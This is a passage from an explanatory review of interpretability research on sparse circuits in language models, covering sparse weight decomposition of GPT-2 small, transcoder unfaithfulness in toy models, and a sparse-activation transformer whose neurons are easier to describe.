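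Ordinary models may also be less tangled than researchers have assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in a language model's MLPs describe its activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and they traced circuits directly through these neurons. If this holds for many tasks, researchers may not need to retrain a model, or even fit a second network to it, before looking for circuits.

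A trained model can also be made sparse. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between the two connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and then adjusted the nonzero values.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Nonzero weights | Text used | Loss |
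|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed | 26.8 million | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Decomposed and adjusted | 26.8 million | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Trained from scratch with sparse weights | 26.8 million | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

Adjusting the model took less than 1% as much text as training one from scratch, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. On two tasks, the adjusted model's circuits were about as small as those of the model trained from scratch. On two others, removing the circuit hurt the adjusted model but hardly affected the one trained from scratch. But these models have lost only about 68% of their weights, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also decomposed a single matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters, which is far from making the whole model readable.

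The main objection to analyzing a network after training is that the explanation may describe the analysis tool instead of the network. One such tool is the transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer with features that are mostly inactive. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a toy model whose logic is known. They can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gives the right outputs but hides the intermediate steps. The toy model shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in real language models.

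Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the activity of neurons sparse rather than the weights. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. A language model then described each of 100 neurons and used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons to reach that loss.

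Korznikov and colleagues knew what each neuron in this model adds to the layer's output, so they could check whether the standard tools recovered it. They gave the tools the right number of features and the right level of sparsity, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Even with this help, both tools recovered the neurons only approximately, and the sparse autoencoder did so poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's features scored 0.71 on average and the sparse autoencoder's 0.47.
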